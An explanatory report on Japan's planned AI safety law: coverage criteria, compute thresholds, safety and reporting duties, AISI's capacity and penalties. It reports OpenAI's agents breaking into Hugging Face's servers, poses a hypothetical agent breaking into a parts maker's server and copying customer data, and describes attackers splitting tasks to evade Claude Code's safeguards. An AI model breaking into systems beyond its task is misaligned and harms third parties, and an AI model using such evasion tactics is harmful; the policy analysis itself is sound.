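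The safety duty had become more concrete. According to IT之家, relaying Kyodo, companies would, for example, have to make their AI refuse questions about topics such as cyberattack methods or the production of biological weapons, and prevent it from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers. The second example closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, although IT之家 does not mention that incident. Faisal also gives maximum penalties, which the draft outline had left open. The detailed criteria for which companies are covered were still to come.

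None of these three news reports quotes a business federation, a lawyers' association, a civil-society group or an opposition party on the outline. Keidanren, a business federation, could object early because it had a seat on the working group, but that seat does not commit it to the result. The newspaper of the Communists, an opposition party, attacked the voluntary copyright principles in the summer as toothless. The party might therefore find indirect penalties too weak, but this is a guess based on its position on a different subject.

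Diet committees attached resolutions to the original Act in which they left room for regulation but also asked for restraint in demands for information. Once the parties take positions on the proposal, both supporters and opponents will be able to quote these resolutions.

### When the bill could reach the Diet

Faisal writes that the government aims to submit the bill in the ordinary Diet session of 2027, but cites no source, and Jiji Press does not name a session. The date is unconfirmed but plausible, because the ordinary session opens in January and normally lasts 150 days. A bill on the same schedule as the original Act would pass in late May, shortly before the session ends.

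Reports appear to conflict on what the government will publish by the end of 2026. On 11 November, according to IT之家, Kyodo reported that the government planned to publish an overall plan for reforming the system by then. That plan would not be the bill itself. In October, Kihara had promised a year-end summary on three other subjects: what a society that uses AI widely should look like, principles for reform, and ways to speed up adoption. He listed "strengthening AI governance" among the matters to settle soon after New Year. The two accounts may refer to different documents, since the working group reports to the expert panel under the AI Strategy Headquarters and Kihara's council is a separate body.

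The council also has its own expert panel, which began work on 24 November and includes Shishido among its twelve members. The panel deals with which professional tasks AI may take over and who is responsible when an AI agent causes a loss, two subjects that readers might expect to find in the penalties bill. In an example from the panel's papers, described by 日本時事新聞, a customer tells a shopping agent to buy earphones for no more than 20,000 yen, and the agent orders a pair for 50,000. The panel has to consider whether the sale is valid, and its officials have not yet proposed who should pay.

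The panel scheduled its second meeting for 3 December. It plans to settle its basic approach to professional tasks before the council meets again that month. Its work on responsibility will continue through 2027 and contribute to a wider reform package around June. By then the Diet could already be voting on penalties for companies that defy the government, while the rules on who compensates people harmed by AI systems may still be under discussion.

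## Which AI providers would be covered, and which would not?

The new duties would apply to a company only if it offered an AI service capable of playing a central part in causing grave harm and people in Japan used that service to a certain extent. The working group set out both conditions in its draft outline of 18 November 2026, 日本時事新聞 reported. IT之家, relaying Kyodo's report on the outline of 27 November, describes them slightly differently: penalties would apply to companies that have a certain number of users in Japan and offer high-performance AI that could cause a serious accident. Neither account gives a figure, and the government still has to settle the detailed criteria.

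The group wrote that the rules should "naturally" apply to foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent. Japan's Telecommunications Business Act already applies to foreign online services, even those with no equipment in Japan, according to the legal guide publisher Chambers. Making foreign companies comply is harder than extending the rules to them.

### Which risks the duties concern

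On 11 November, officials showed the working group a four-cell grid that divides AI by performance and type of risk. They saw a strong need for hard law in only one cell.

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| **AI above a certain level of performance** | Hard law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| **Other AI** | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

A week later, in the draft outline, the group described the specified risks as those that had become prominent since the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act: cyberattacks, CBRNE terrorism and unexpected AI behavior that could seriously disrupt society. The group rejected a general law on every AI risk and wanted new rules only where "unknown risks" that existing laws did not cover, or harm on an unprecedented scale, were becoming concrete.

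The plan classifies risks as well as companies, so it could impose binding duties on a provider for one risk but not another. The provider of a powerful chatbot would have to take safety measures if the chatbot could help someone attack a power grid, but existing laws and guidelines would apply if it treated job applicants unfairly. The sexualized images that people made with Grok would apparently also fall outside the new rules, however capable the model. The government complained that companies could ignore its inquiries, but they could probably still do so for harms of this kind.

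The bottom-left cell contains weaker AI that people use for the most harmful purposes, such as a small model that helps a criminal write a virus. Existing law punishes the criminal, and a weak model adds little to what they could do with a search engine. This reasoning holds only if the government draws the line between weak and powerful models in the right place.

For AI outside the binding rules, the main guidance for companies would be the AI business guidelines, which two ministries issue jointly. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications began updating them on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The ministry proposes separate lists of measures for developers, providers and users of AI agents and robots, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and stopping it when something goes wrong. The new version is due in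 March 2027 and will have no legal force.

### What counts as use in Japan

The working group justified the condition about use by arguing that a domestic law should apply only to services that could cause serious harm in Japan, and that a company must be able to tell that it has legal duties. A developer in Toronto with three Japanese customers, for example, might never hear of the law.

But the number of users a service has in Japan is a poor measure of the danger it poses there. Criminals in another country could use a chatbot with no Japanese customers to attack a hospital in Osaka, and the chatbot's provider would have had no duties under Japanese law. The government could avoid this gap by covering any service that could harm people in Japan, but almost every powerful model on the internet could do so. Most providers would then have duties they did not know about, which is what the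 group wanted to prevent.

The two published descriptions also differ on what the state would count. The draft outline's phrase, "used to a certain extent", could refer to accounts, requests or sales. IT之家's wording, "a certain number of users", is narrower and could miss a developer that sells mainly to businesses. Such a developer might have 200 corporate customers in Japan that build its model into products for millions of people, but if only the customers counted as users, its total would be 200.

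### Would the state name the companies?

Faisal reports that the state would designate AI developers as "specified service providers", based on how many users they have and how well their products perform. Designation does not appear in any other account of the proposal, including *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, IT之家's summary and 日本時事新聞's detailed article on the draft outline. It is therefore unconfirmed, although the two criteria match those in Kyodo's report.

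Japan has used designation to regulate technology companies before. Under a law on the transparency of online platforms, the government designates "specified digital platform providers", which then have extra obligations. In October 2024, the Japan Fair Trade Commission published a draft order for a competition law on smartphone software, which proposed designating providers with at least 40 million users for each type of software, according to *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (2024).

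A threshold of 40 million users, about a third of Japan's population, would make little sense for AI. At the 9.1 percent rate of use given in the 2025 interim report, only about 11 million people in Japan would have used generative AI at all, so no provider could have qualified. Use has probably grown since then. More fundamentally, competition law deals with market power, which comes from having many customers, but one person with a sufficiently capable AI model could do serious damage.

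Designation would suit the group's wish for predictability, because companies would know whether they had duties and when those duties began. But it could lag behind the market. A new chatbot can gain millions of users in weeks, while officials need time to collect figures, test the model and hear the company's objections. If companies had to assess themselves instead, their duties could begin on the day they met the threshold, but the state might not find out about a company that judged itself too leniently.

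### How to measure performance

The Cabinet Office gave the working group two foreign examples at its first meeting. Both rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", a large-scale danger to society, if its training took at least 10²⁵ FLOP. California and some other US states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and call the models above it "frontier models". 日本時事新聞 describes both thresholds in its article on the first draft.

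The two thresholds also differ in legal effect. The American threshold is part of a definition, so a model below it is not a frontier model. The European threshold creates a presumption, which a provider can try to rebut by showing that its model is less dangerous than its compute suggests.

Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its training compute with a common rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

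Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model needs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and the training procedure needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

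| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | EU line (10²⁵) | Californian line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

The second model would count as high-performance AI if Japan copied the European figure, but not if it copied the Californian one. The choice matters most for developers just behind the leaders, and some of those developers may be Japanese.

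The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, and many recent developers have adopted designs that use only some of a model's parameters at a time. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion of them for any one token would therefore take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is a tenth of the figure for the 400-billion-parameter model in the table and below both foreign thresholds, although the model is larger.

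Compute has an advantage for a regulator because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and outsiders who know the inputs can check the arithmetic. This fits the aim the working group stated in the draft outline, which is to make the criteria clear and predictable.

At the group's first meeting, one speaker raised the main objection. The speaker expected the necessary compute to fall over time and said that the state would also need to classify models by measuring their abilities. As developers improve their methods and data, they can reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the requirement halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at first would take only 10²⁵ after a little over three years. New models with that ability would then fall far below a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ but be just as dangerous as the first one. The halving time is only an illustration, but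 any steady decline would eventually lead to the same result.

The government could lower the training-compute threshold every few years, but the rules would then cover more and more models that had used that much compute for harmless purposes, and developers could not plan for the changes. Training compute also doesn't reflect every source of a model's ability. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a much stronger one, or let a finished model work longer on each problem, without adding much training compute.

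The alternative is to test what a model can do. Evaluators could check whether it can break into a copy of a company's network or guide a beginner through making a pathogen. This is closer to the group's definition, which concerns the ability to play a central part in causing grave harm and does not mention size. Faisal writes that AISI would carry out technical assessments of performance, but the other accounts do not confirm this.

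Tests have weaknesses too. The result depends on the evaluators' tools, time and skill, so a model that fails to break into the network for one team might succeed for another. Users may also discover new ways to use a model months after its release. A developer that has to wait for a test can't know in advance whether the law will apply, which is the uncertainty the group wanted to avoid. Someone also has to decide which of the thousands of available models to test.

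The two methods work better together. The state could use a compute threshold as a simple first filter, then test models near or above it, adding a small model that is dangerous or removing a large one that is harmless. The working group has not chosen a method. Tests would fit its definition better, but a compute threshold would better address its concern for predictability.

### Specialized services, resellers and users

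In the draft outline, the group proposed considering an exemption for services whose design makes them low-risk, for example because they do only one job. A translation service or a program that reads X-rays would be an obvious candidate. But specialized systems can still be dangerous, such as a tool that only finds weaknesses in software or a model that only designs proteins. The group's wording allows for this, because the exemption depends on low risk, and specialization is only one possible reason for it. A customer-service chatbot built on a very capable general model is harder to classify, because a determined user may get it to discuss explosives even if it is meant to handle refunds.

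Many Japanese companies build another company's AI into their services rather than develop such a model themselves. The group thought it reasonable for the original provider to take the safety measures. It wrote that the state should "consider carefully" before giving the same duties to a company that merely incorporates AI whose safety the law already ensures, because doing so could hold back innovation. The original provider also knows the model better and can fix a problem once for all its customers.

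This is a weaker promise than a full exemption. It also assumes that the company only incorporates the model and that the original provider has legal duties. A company might retrain the model on its own data and unintentionally weaken its refusals, or connect it to a system that controls machinery. The original provider may not know about either change. The group has not indicated how much a company could alter a model before becoming responsible for it.

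Users would be exempt from the penalties, according to IT之家. In the first draft, officials explained that criminal law and industry-specific laws can deal with much of what users do, and that soft law could help with the rest. The government's AI Strategy Team reasoned similarly in a May 2024 paper, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について（概要）*. It asked whether a law might be needed for developers of high-risk, high-impact AI, but left companies that provide or use such AI mainly to industry laws.

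But the same paper noted that some essential infrastructure has no industry law. It called a flexible response desirable there, but said this needed more discussion. If an operator of such infrastructure gave an AI agent wide access to its control systems and the agent shut them down by mistake, the new duties would not apply to the operator, because it is a user. The model's provider would have duties, but it would not have decided how much access the agent received.

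### Models that are not yet on the market

A developer can run a new model for months before releasing it, first to test it and then perhaps to help its own staff. One of the most important open questions is whether the Japanese law would apply before release. In the first draft, officials postponed deciding how to regulate research, development and the provision of services. Kyodo reported on 11 November that the government would discuss which of these activities to regulate, according to IT之家.

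The draft outline suggests that unreleased models would not be covered. The companies concerned are "AI service providers", which the group defines as companies that offer information processing with AI as a service. A model that only its developer uses is not a service to anyone and has no users in Japan. The group had reasons for caution, since it did not want to regulate development itself and recognized that the techniques for building advanced models are often trade secrets. Google had asked that companies have no duties before they release a model.

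A model can cause harm before its release. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. If the duty to stop AI from breaking into other companies' servers began only at release, it might not cover another break-in like that one.

Coverage depends largely on whether the duties attach to a service or to a company. If they attach to a service, the law would apply to each model separately and exclude unreleased ones. If they attach to a company, OpenAI would be covered because of ChatGPT and might then have to take precautions with every powerful model it runs, including unreleased ones. Faisal's account slightly supports the company reading because it describes the state designating developers, but the article does not discuss unreleased models. Even under that reading, a developer that has released nothing in Japan would not be covered.

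### Open-weight models without a known developer

In October, members of the working group asked how to deal with open-weight models whose developer is unknown. The developer can be unknown when someone publishes a model under a false name, or when many people in turn have each changed the model a little.

The group has given no reason for leaving these models out and may not intend to exclude them, but covering them is difficult in practice. The state can't send an order to an unknown person. It also can't count the users of a program that people run on their own computers, so it can't check whether a model meets the condition about use in Japan. The equal safety standards that Google requested would do little for models with no known provider to meet them.

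Open weights also weaken safety measures. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can quickly improve the model's refusals or close a suspicious customer's account. Once people have downloaded a model, they can train it to stop refusing, and the developer cannot prevent or detect this.

The state could try to hold someone else responsible, such as the company that rents out computers with the model installed, the website that distributes the file, or the person who removed the safeguards. A hosting company that sells answers from the model seems to fit the definition of an AI service provider. A website that only stores the file for download probably does not, because it doesn't use the AI to process information. Someone who runs the model at home for personal purposes is a user.

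### Four cases

An American company with a popular general chatbot and several million users in Japan would almost certainly be covered. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, which the government apparently has in mind, Faisal names Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The company's small, cheap models might still fall below the performance threshold. If the company gave its most powerful new model to only fifty selected customers, none of them in Japan, and the state counted users separately for each model, the law would not cover the company's most dangerous product.

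A Japanese company that puts this chatbot into its accounting software without changing the model would probably not have the same duties. The American provider would be responsible for making the model refuse dangerous requests. The Japanese company might still have to pass on information after an accident, since it knows who its customers are, but the draft outline does not settle this. If the company retrained the model to find weaknesses in clients' networks, it could no longer argue that it had only added someone else's AI to its product.

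Suppose next that a Japanese cloud company downloads a Chinese open-weight model and sells access to it from servers in Tokyo. The Chinese developer may have few direct users in Japan and may not know about the Japanese service. If the state counted only direct users, the law might not cover the developer, even if thousands of people in Japan used its model every day. The cloud company is the more natural candidate for coverage because it offers the service. It could not easily argue that the developer was taking care of safety, because that argument depends on the developer having legal duties. The cloud company might therefore have duties that the accounting company avoids, although neither developed the model it sells. Coverage would also depend on how the state measures performance, because an efficient Chinese model could fall below a compute threshold and still do well in a test of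 hacking skills.

A small Japanese developer that trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and sold it to local governments for drafting letters would be outside the law on any plausible reading. Training the model would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one-eightieth of the European threshold. The guidelines would still apply to the developer.

That could change if the same developer retrained a large open-weight model for a few days. If only its own training counted, the figure would be tiny, but if the original training also counted, a company with ten employees could exceed the threshold. Under an ability test, the model's origin would not matter, and the developer would be covered if the finished model was dangerous enough and enough people in Japan used it. The published criteria contain no exemption for small companies.

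## What would covered companies have to do, and who would check it?

A company that met both criteria would have to protect against the specified risks and tell the state when something went wrong. The working group's draft outline of 18 November 2026 described the safety duty only as taking measures to secure safety from risks posed by AI, 日本時事新聞 reported. Press accounts of the 27 November outline add only a few examples. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* mentions measures to prevent cyberattacks, and Kyodo's two examples, relayed by IT之家, are refusing dangerous requests and preventing unexpected break-ins. Neither account includes a technical standard, so it is unclear how much a company would have to do.

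### Refusing dangerous requests

Providers teach a model to refuse harmful requests mainly during training, by rewarding it when it does. Most also add a filter, a separate program that scans questions and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Before release, testers try to get around both, for instance by posing as novelists or asking in a less common language. After release, providers look for harmful requests that got through and close the accounts that sent them.

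Under the reported procedure, the state would step in when it judged a company's measures insufficient, not whenever a model gave one bad answer. This points to a looser duty than requiring a model never to answer a dangerous question, a rule every provider would breach within days. But officials would then need a way to tell careful providers from careless ones.

Questions about hacking are harder to handle than questions about biology. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a pathogen, but security staff ask about attack methods every day, and a model that refused every such question would be useless for the defensive work that the government wants AI to do. IT之家 describes the forbidden questions as ones that may involve terrorism, a narrower duty that is hard to apply because a provider rarely knows why someone is asking.

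Refusals also do little against an attacker who divides the work into harmless-looking pieces. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April plan by Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) for strengthening AISI, summarizes a case that Anthropic had made public. In September 2025 a group with Chinese government support used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run cyberattacks in which humans did only 10 to 20 percent of the work. The group split each attack into separate technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses and checking stolen passwords, which made the misuse very hard to detect.

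A provider has to study an account's activity over hours or days to catch such a group, because a filter that checks one question at a time may not flag anything. Such monitoring would fit Jiji's broader description, though it is not among Kyodo's two examples.

A provider could also check who its users are. It could give its best hacking model only to security firms and infrastructure operators that had proved their identity, and offer everyone else a more restricted version. Neither the draft outline's five items nor press accounts of the November outline mention such a duty. The state might still include identity checks later among the measures it asks a particular company to take. These checks would have drawbacks, since criminals can steal a verified account and a two-person security firm may struggle to prove that it is genuine.

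### Keeping agents out of other companies' servers

Preventing unplanned break-ins is a different task, because they can happen when no user has asked for anything harmful. An agent pursuing a legitimate goal may break into someone else's computer because that is the quickest way to achieve it, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face in July 2026.

A company can limit what an agent can reach, even though it cannot list every surprising thing the agent might do. During tests, it can run the agent on computers with no internet access. It can give the agent only the passwords its task requires, record every action, and have a second system halt the agent when its behavior looks abnormal. It can also require a person's approval before the agent takes a risky step. Isolation works less well for a product, because customers buy agents largely for their ability to use websites and other companies'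 systems.

Some of these measures are already in Japan's voluntary AI business guidelines. In March 2026 the two ministries that issue the guidelines added passages on minimal permissions and human approval for agents, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The communications ministry has since acknowledged that these passages are basic and merely appended to older text. Officials could judge compliance with the legal duty against the revised guidelines instead of writing a new technical standard, but nothing published so far links the guidelines to the duty.

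### What the companies have already promised

Much of this would be familiar to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American companies the government apparently has in mind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to testing its models for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities, and to having safeguards in place before releasing a model that reached a "high" level. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied stricter safeguards to a model's ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but set no comparable threshold for cyberattacks and promised only further study of them.

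The companies wrote these frameworks and can rewrite them. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of what it says. A Japanese duty would let someone outside the company find its promises too weak. For a company that already keeps its promises, the extra work might mostly be showing Japanese officials what it does.

### Two ways for the state to learn of a danger

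A company would have to report serious harm on its own initiative and also answer when officials used report collection. Officials would learn from incident reports about events they would otherwise miss, but only after the damage. They could use report collection earlier, once serious harm was likely, but only to ask about dangers they had already heard of. If an AI agent entered a hospital's network and left without doing anything, the company might not have to report it, since no serious harm occurred, and officials would have no reason to ask. Near misses like this are often the most useful warnings, but the outline as reported gives officials no dependable way to learn of them.

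The government has not yet defined "serious". Deaths would surely count, but a theft of customer records or an hour without electricity might not. One model is the European Union's AI Act, whose definition of a serious incident includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. If the definition is vague, cautious companies would report trivial faults while others would report almost nothing.

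The reporting deadline is also undecided, as is the point from which it would run. A company may learn of an intrusion weeks after it happened, and may need more days to establish that its own model was responsible. California allows developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European law requires a report "without undue delay". A two-stage rule, with a short notice immediately and a full report later, would suit the working group's aim of getting information quickly.

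The group also hasn't said which body companies would contact. The Cabinet Office runs AI policy, the National Cybersecurity Office deals with attacks, and AISI has the technical role. A company that had to work out which one to call during an attack would lose time, so having a single contact point matters more than which body provides it.

The scope of report collection is just as unclear. Officials might want a model's test results, the records of what an agent did, or the names of customers whose accounts were used in an attack. Test results can reveal how a company builds its models, and customer records raise privacy concerns. Faisal reports that the state could also carry out on-site inspections of companies with inadequate safety measures. The other accounts do not mention inspections, which would be a considerably stronger power than demanding documents.

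### Trade secrets and repeated reports

According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the working group responded to companies' worries about trade secrets by promising only to consider having officials take account of information that needs protection when they apply the law. It did not promise to add protections to the law itself.

National civil servants in Japan already have a legal duty of confidentiality, but the information might reach people outside the ministry that received it. AISI relies heavily on outside bodies. For example, it has hired NEC and other companies to develop a tool that automatically checks whether an AI produces harmful output, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府). NEC builds its own language models. If AISI gave such a contractor access to an American competitor's unreleased model or safety tests, the competitor would have good reason to object. The April plan proposes using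 Japan's security clearance system to control information at AISI. Clearance helps keep secrets from foreign governments, but preventing a contractor from using a rival's secrets would require a separate rule.

Too much secrecy can also cause problems. AISI helps run the expert group that is revising the list of AI risks in the business guidelines. That group met three times between August and October 2026, and each time the organizers withheld their explanatory papers without giving a reason on the website, as 日本時事新聞 complained. If AISI treated incident reports the same way, companies' secrets would be safe, but hospitals and banks might not learn of a danger that concerned them. Publishing a summary without technical details would largely meet both needs.

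The government can avoid duplicate reports under Japanese laws by accepting one form and sending copies to the relevant authorities. Aligning the form with foreign law is harder, because the European Union and California define incidents differently, and a form that satisfied both might omit information Japan wanted.

Anthropic's request that one evaluation and one report count in every country goes further than making rules compatible. The case is good for evaluations, because testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon takes rare expertise and the result is the same in every country. If the UK AI Security Institute has tested a model thoroughly, a second test in Tokyo may add little and take up the time of specialists who could be examining something else.

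Some results, however, depend on the country. A model that refuses a dangerous question in English may answer it in Japanese, since developers usually have less Japanese material to train and test with. AISI has taken up this problem, and in May 2026 its director, Akiko Murakami, presented a project to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan (村上, 2026, *JAI-Trust*). Japan could accept foreign evaluations of abilities that don't depend on language and add its own test of refusals in Japanese.

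AISI would also need to see the foreign results in full. It could not learn from a two-page certificate which attacks the testers tried or how long they spent. If companies could choose whose evaluation counted, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient evaluator.

A single incident report is less attractive, because a state whose hospitals are under attack needs to question the provider directly and can't wait for another government to forward a document. A shared form still makes sense, since the facts of an incident are the same everywhere. Anthropic's related proposal is to count reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards the legal duty. Companies use those reports to describe their general practices, so the proposal would mainly help with regular reporting, which the draft outline doesn't include.

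### Can AISI judge a frontier model?

The draft outline gives AISI a larger role but does not define it, and someone has to decide whether a company's measures are good enough. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the institute's creation in December 2023, a month after Britain hosted the first AI safety summit. Its office is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, and twelve ministries and government bodies take part in its work, according to AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). AISI is not an independent regulator. Its director, Murakami, is also an executive of the insurance group SOMPO.

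AISI has mostly published guidance, including guides on evaluating AI systems, responding to incidents and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Companies can use these guides to check their own products, but the guides give the government no information about whether those products are safe.

In the draft outline, the working group wrote that AISI carries out safety evaluations of AI models. Seven months earlier, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) found that AISI had too few resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, and that it did not look for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. One dataset that AISI had shared with other countries under its own name came from a partner, the National Institute of Informatics. The economy ministry (経済産業省) had reached a similar conclusion in January in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026),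 and also blamed a shortage of staff and money. AISI may have improved since April, but it could not test models then and is unlikely to have become expert at evaluating the most advanced ones by November.

The Cabinet Office compared it with the UK AI Security Institute:

| | AISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 2024 | November 2023 |
| Staff | 31, including people with other posts (April 2026) | More than 200, including 90 specialists (September 2025) |
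| Staff planned | 60 in fiscal 2026, 100 by fiscal 2028 | 300 |
| Money | 380 million yen in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget | £100 million at the start, about 20 billion yen |
| Access | Cooperation memorandum with Anthropic | Privileged access to leading models and priority use of computers |

AISI had less than a sixth of the staff of its British counterpart. The funding gap has narrowed because the government set aside 8.8 billion yen for AISI in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. Only part of that would go towards testing frontier models, and the plan describes this part as a study to prepare for a dedicated test facility. The rest covers work such as checking Japanese-language output and researching the safety of robots that work alongside people.

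The government's staffing targets for AISI differ. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, on a par with Britain. Four months later, the Cabinet Office's roadmap set a target of only 100 by fiscal 2028, half the number the UK AI Security Institute already had in 2025. To reach 60 quickly, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend AISI about 13 officials. Five would work on guidelines and certification for fields such as health care and robotics, and only three on AI security and national security, the subjects closest to the new law.

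Hiring specialists is difficult too. In December 2025 the Liberal Democratic Party asked the government to let AISI pay more than civil service salaries. During the spring review of the AI basic plan, one participant warned that better-paying companies poach people others have trained, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). Another said it was debatable whether AISI should go beyond technical support on national security. AISI could hardly avoid doing so if it had to judge whether a model could help terrorists.

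A small team with early access to a model may learn more than a large one that has to use the public version, with all its filters on. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had only about 30 staff in 2024, by the Cabinet Office's figures, but it had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

AISI's access is modest by comparison. On 29 October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic, mainly to exchange information about evaluation, develop tests and benchmarks, and discuss where AI is heading. None of these requires Anthropic to hand over a model. The Cabinet Office hopes to evaluate new products from companies that sign such memoranda, and the Liberal Democratic Party wants developers around the world to commission AISI to test their models before release. Both would need the companies' consent. The bill could make access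 a right, but if it does not cover unreleased models, early testing will remain voluntary.

AISI's purpose is to serve the government's goal of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. That suits an institute that writes guides, but it is in some tension with telling the government that a popular product is unsafe, which AISI may have to do. For that, it would need enough independence to disappoint the companies whose cooperation it relies on.

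For the first few years, AISI could realistically read incident reports, advise officials on what to ask, and test models in Japanese, while relying on British or American partners for the hardest evaluations. It belongs to a ten-member international network of such institutes, which includes the United States, Britain and the European Union. AISI would not need a much larger staff for this, but its partners would have to share what they know.

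### An example: a break-in at a parts maker

Suppose a covered American provider sells an agent that compares suppliers for businesses, and runs the agent on its own computers. While looking for prices, the agent finds a weakness in the server of a car-parts maker in Nagoya. Without being told to, it gets in and copies a file with the names and orders of 3,000 customers.

1. The provider's monitoring system notices the intrusion the next day, and staff stop the agent. The provider had a duty to prevent such acts, and the agent was a commercial service with users in Japan, so the law would probably apply. Open: whether it would also apply if the agent had been an unreleased model in a test.

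2. The provider has to decide whether the harm is serious. The agent damaged nothing and nobody was hurt, but it took confidential data. Open: the definition of serious harm, and whether the provider may make this judgment alone.

3. If the harm is serious, the provider reports it. Open: the deadline, the recipient and what the report must contain. The provider would also have to check its duties abroad. The theft might not count as a critical safety incident in California, where the definition concentrates on death, injury and catastrophic risk.

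4. The parts maker is not an AI provider and would have no duty under the new law. Japan's privacy law may require it to notify the Personal Information Protection Commission of the leak. It may know only that someone broke in, and not that the intruder was an AI agent. Open: whether the provider must tell the victim, and whether the commission and the body that receives AI incident reports would compare notes.

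5. The government uses report collection to ask whether the agent entered other servers and why the safeguards failed. If the provider had decided in step 2 that the harm was not serious, the government might learn of the case only from the parts maker or the press, and this would be its first contact with the provider. Open: how likely further harm must be before the government can ask, which records it can demand, how fast the provider must answer, and how officials would protect any trade secrets.

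6. AISI examines the answers. Ideally, it would run the same agent against a copy of the parts maker's server, before and after the provider's repairs, to see whether they work. Open: whether AISI would have any legal right to the model, and whether it would have the staff and computers for the test.

7. Officials judge whether the provider's precautions were sufficient. If they find them lacking, they can recommend improvements. Open: the standard they would apply, and whether they would have to follow AISI's advice.

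## How would a company come to be punished?

A company would be penalized only if it defied a government order, according to Kyodo's account of the 27 November outline, relayed by IT之家. If the government judged a company's safety measures insufficient, it would first recommend improvements. If the company ignored the recommendation, the government would order it to make them. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, the Jiji Press report, also mentions punishment only for businesses that disobey orders.

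Two weeks earlier, Kyodo had described a narrower use of orders. IT之家, relaying Kyodo's report, said the government would issue them to companies that refused to talk after something had gone wrong, mainly when frontier AI had run out of control or played a part in an attack. In the later account, officials could start with a recommendation as soon as a test showed that a chatbot's safeguards were weak, without waiting for an accident.

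The draft outline of 18 November is not entirely clear about which failures would be punished. In explaining its reasoning, the working group supported penalties for companies that do not comply with a request for a report or with a recommendation. But its list of what the law should contain mentioned breaches of the reporting duty and of orders, according to 日本時事新聞. Under the first version, prosecutors could charge a company that had never received a binding instruction about safety.

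The list is probably the better guide, because both news reports on the later outline agree with it, and if a company could be punished for ignoring a recommendation, the recommendation would really be an order. The group may only have meant that ignoring a recommendation starts a process that can end in a penalty. This will remain unclear until the government publishes the bill.

### Silence and false answers

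A company could become liable much sooner by withholding information. Officials could seek a penalty for an unreported incident or an unanswered demand for information without first issuing a recommendation or an order. Faisal says false reports would also be punishable. Otherwise, a company could respond to a demand for test results by inventing them.

However, punishing a company for failing to volunteer a report doesn't fit easily with the group's principle of penalizing companies that fail to respond to the state, because a provider that hides an incident has not yet received any request. The drafters could punish it anyway, on the grounds that a duty to report is clear enough without a reminder. Or they could punish only unanswered requests, but then a company could keep quiet about an incident and wait to see whether officials found out. The press accounts of the November outline don't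 settle this.

### Inspections and public naming

Faisal reports that officials could inspect companies and publicly name those that failed to comply with recommendations or orders. Both powers are common in Japanese regulatory law, so the report is plausible, but neither appears in the draft outline's list.

Under other Japanese statutes, inspectors can usually enter business premises, question staff and examine documents. They can't force their way in or search for evidence of a crime, which generally requires a judge's warrant. Companies let them in because refusing is an offence. A visit to an AI provider would be useful only if the inspectors could see test records and logs, which may be stored elsewhere.

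Until the government issued an order, public naming would be the only consequence of ignoring a recommendation. A provider that sells to Japanese banks and hospitals could lose contracts within days of being named. Naming would do much less harm to companies that care little about their image in Japan, and these are the companies the government wants penalties for.

Naming also has fewer safeguards. Officials don't normally have to hear a company before publishing its name, and a later correction may not bring its customers back. In 1996 Japan's health ministry publicly linked radish sprouts to a deadly food poisoning outbreak in Sakai, and sales collapsed. The growers sued, and courts awarded them damages for the way the ministry made the announcement. Officials could make a similar mistake with AI if they blamed a model for an attack before properly tracing the attack's source.

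### Why the penalty is indirect

One reason for an indirect penalty is that the working group wants to keep promoting AI. If developers could be prosecuted for a bad decision about safety, some might drop useful projects or move them abroad. A criminal penalty would also worsen the excessive caution that members warned about in October.

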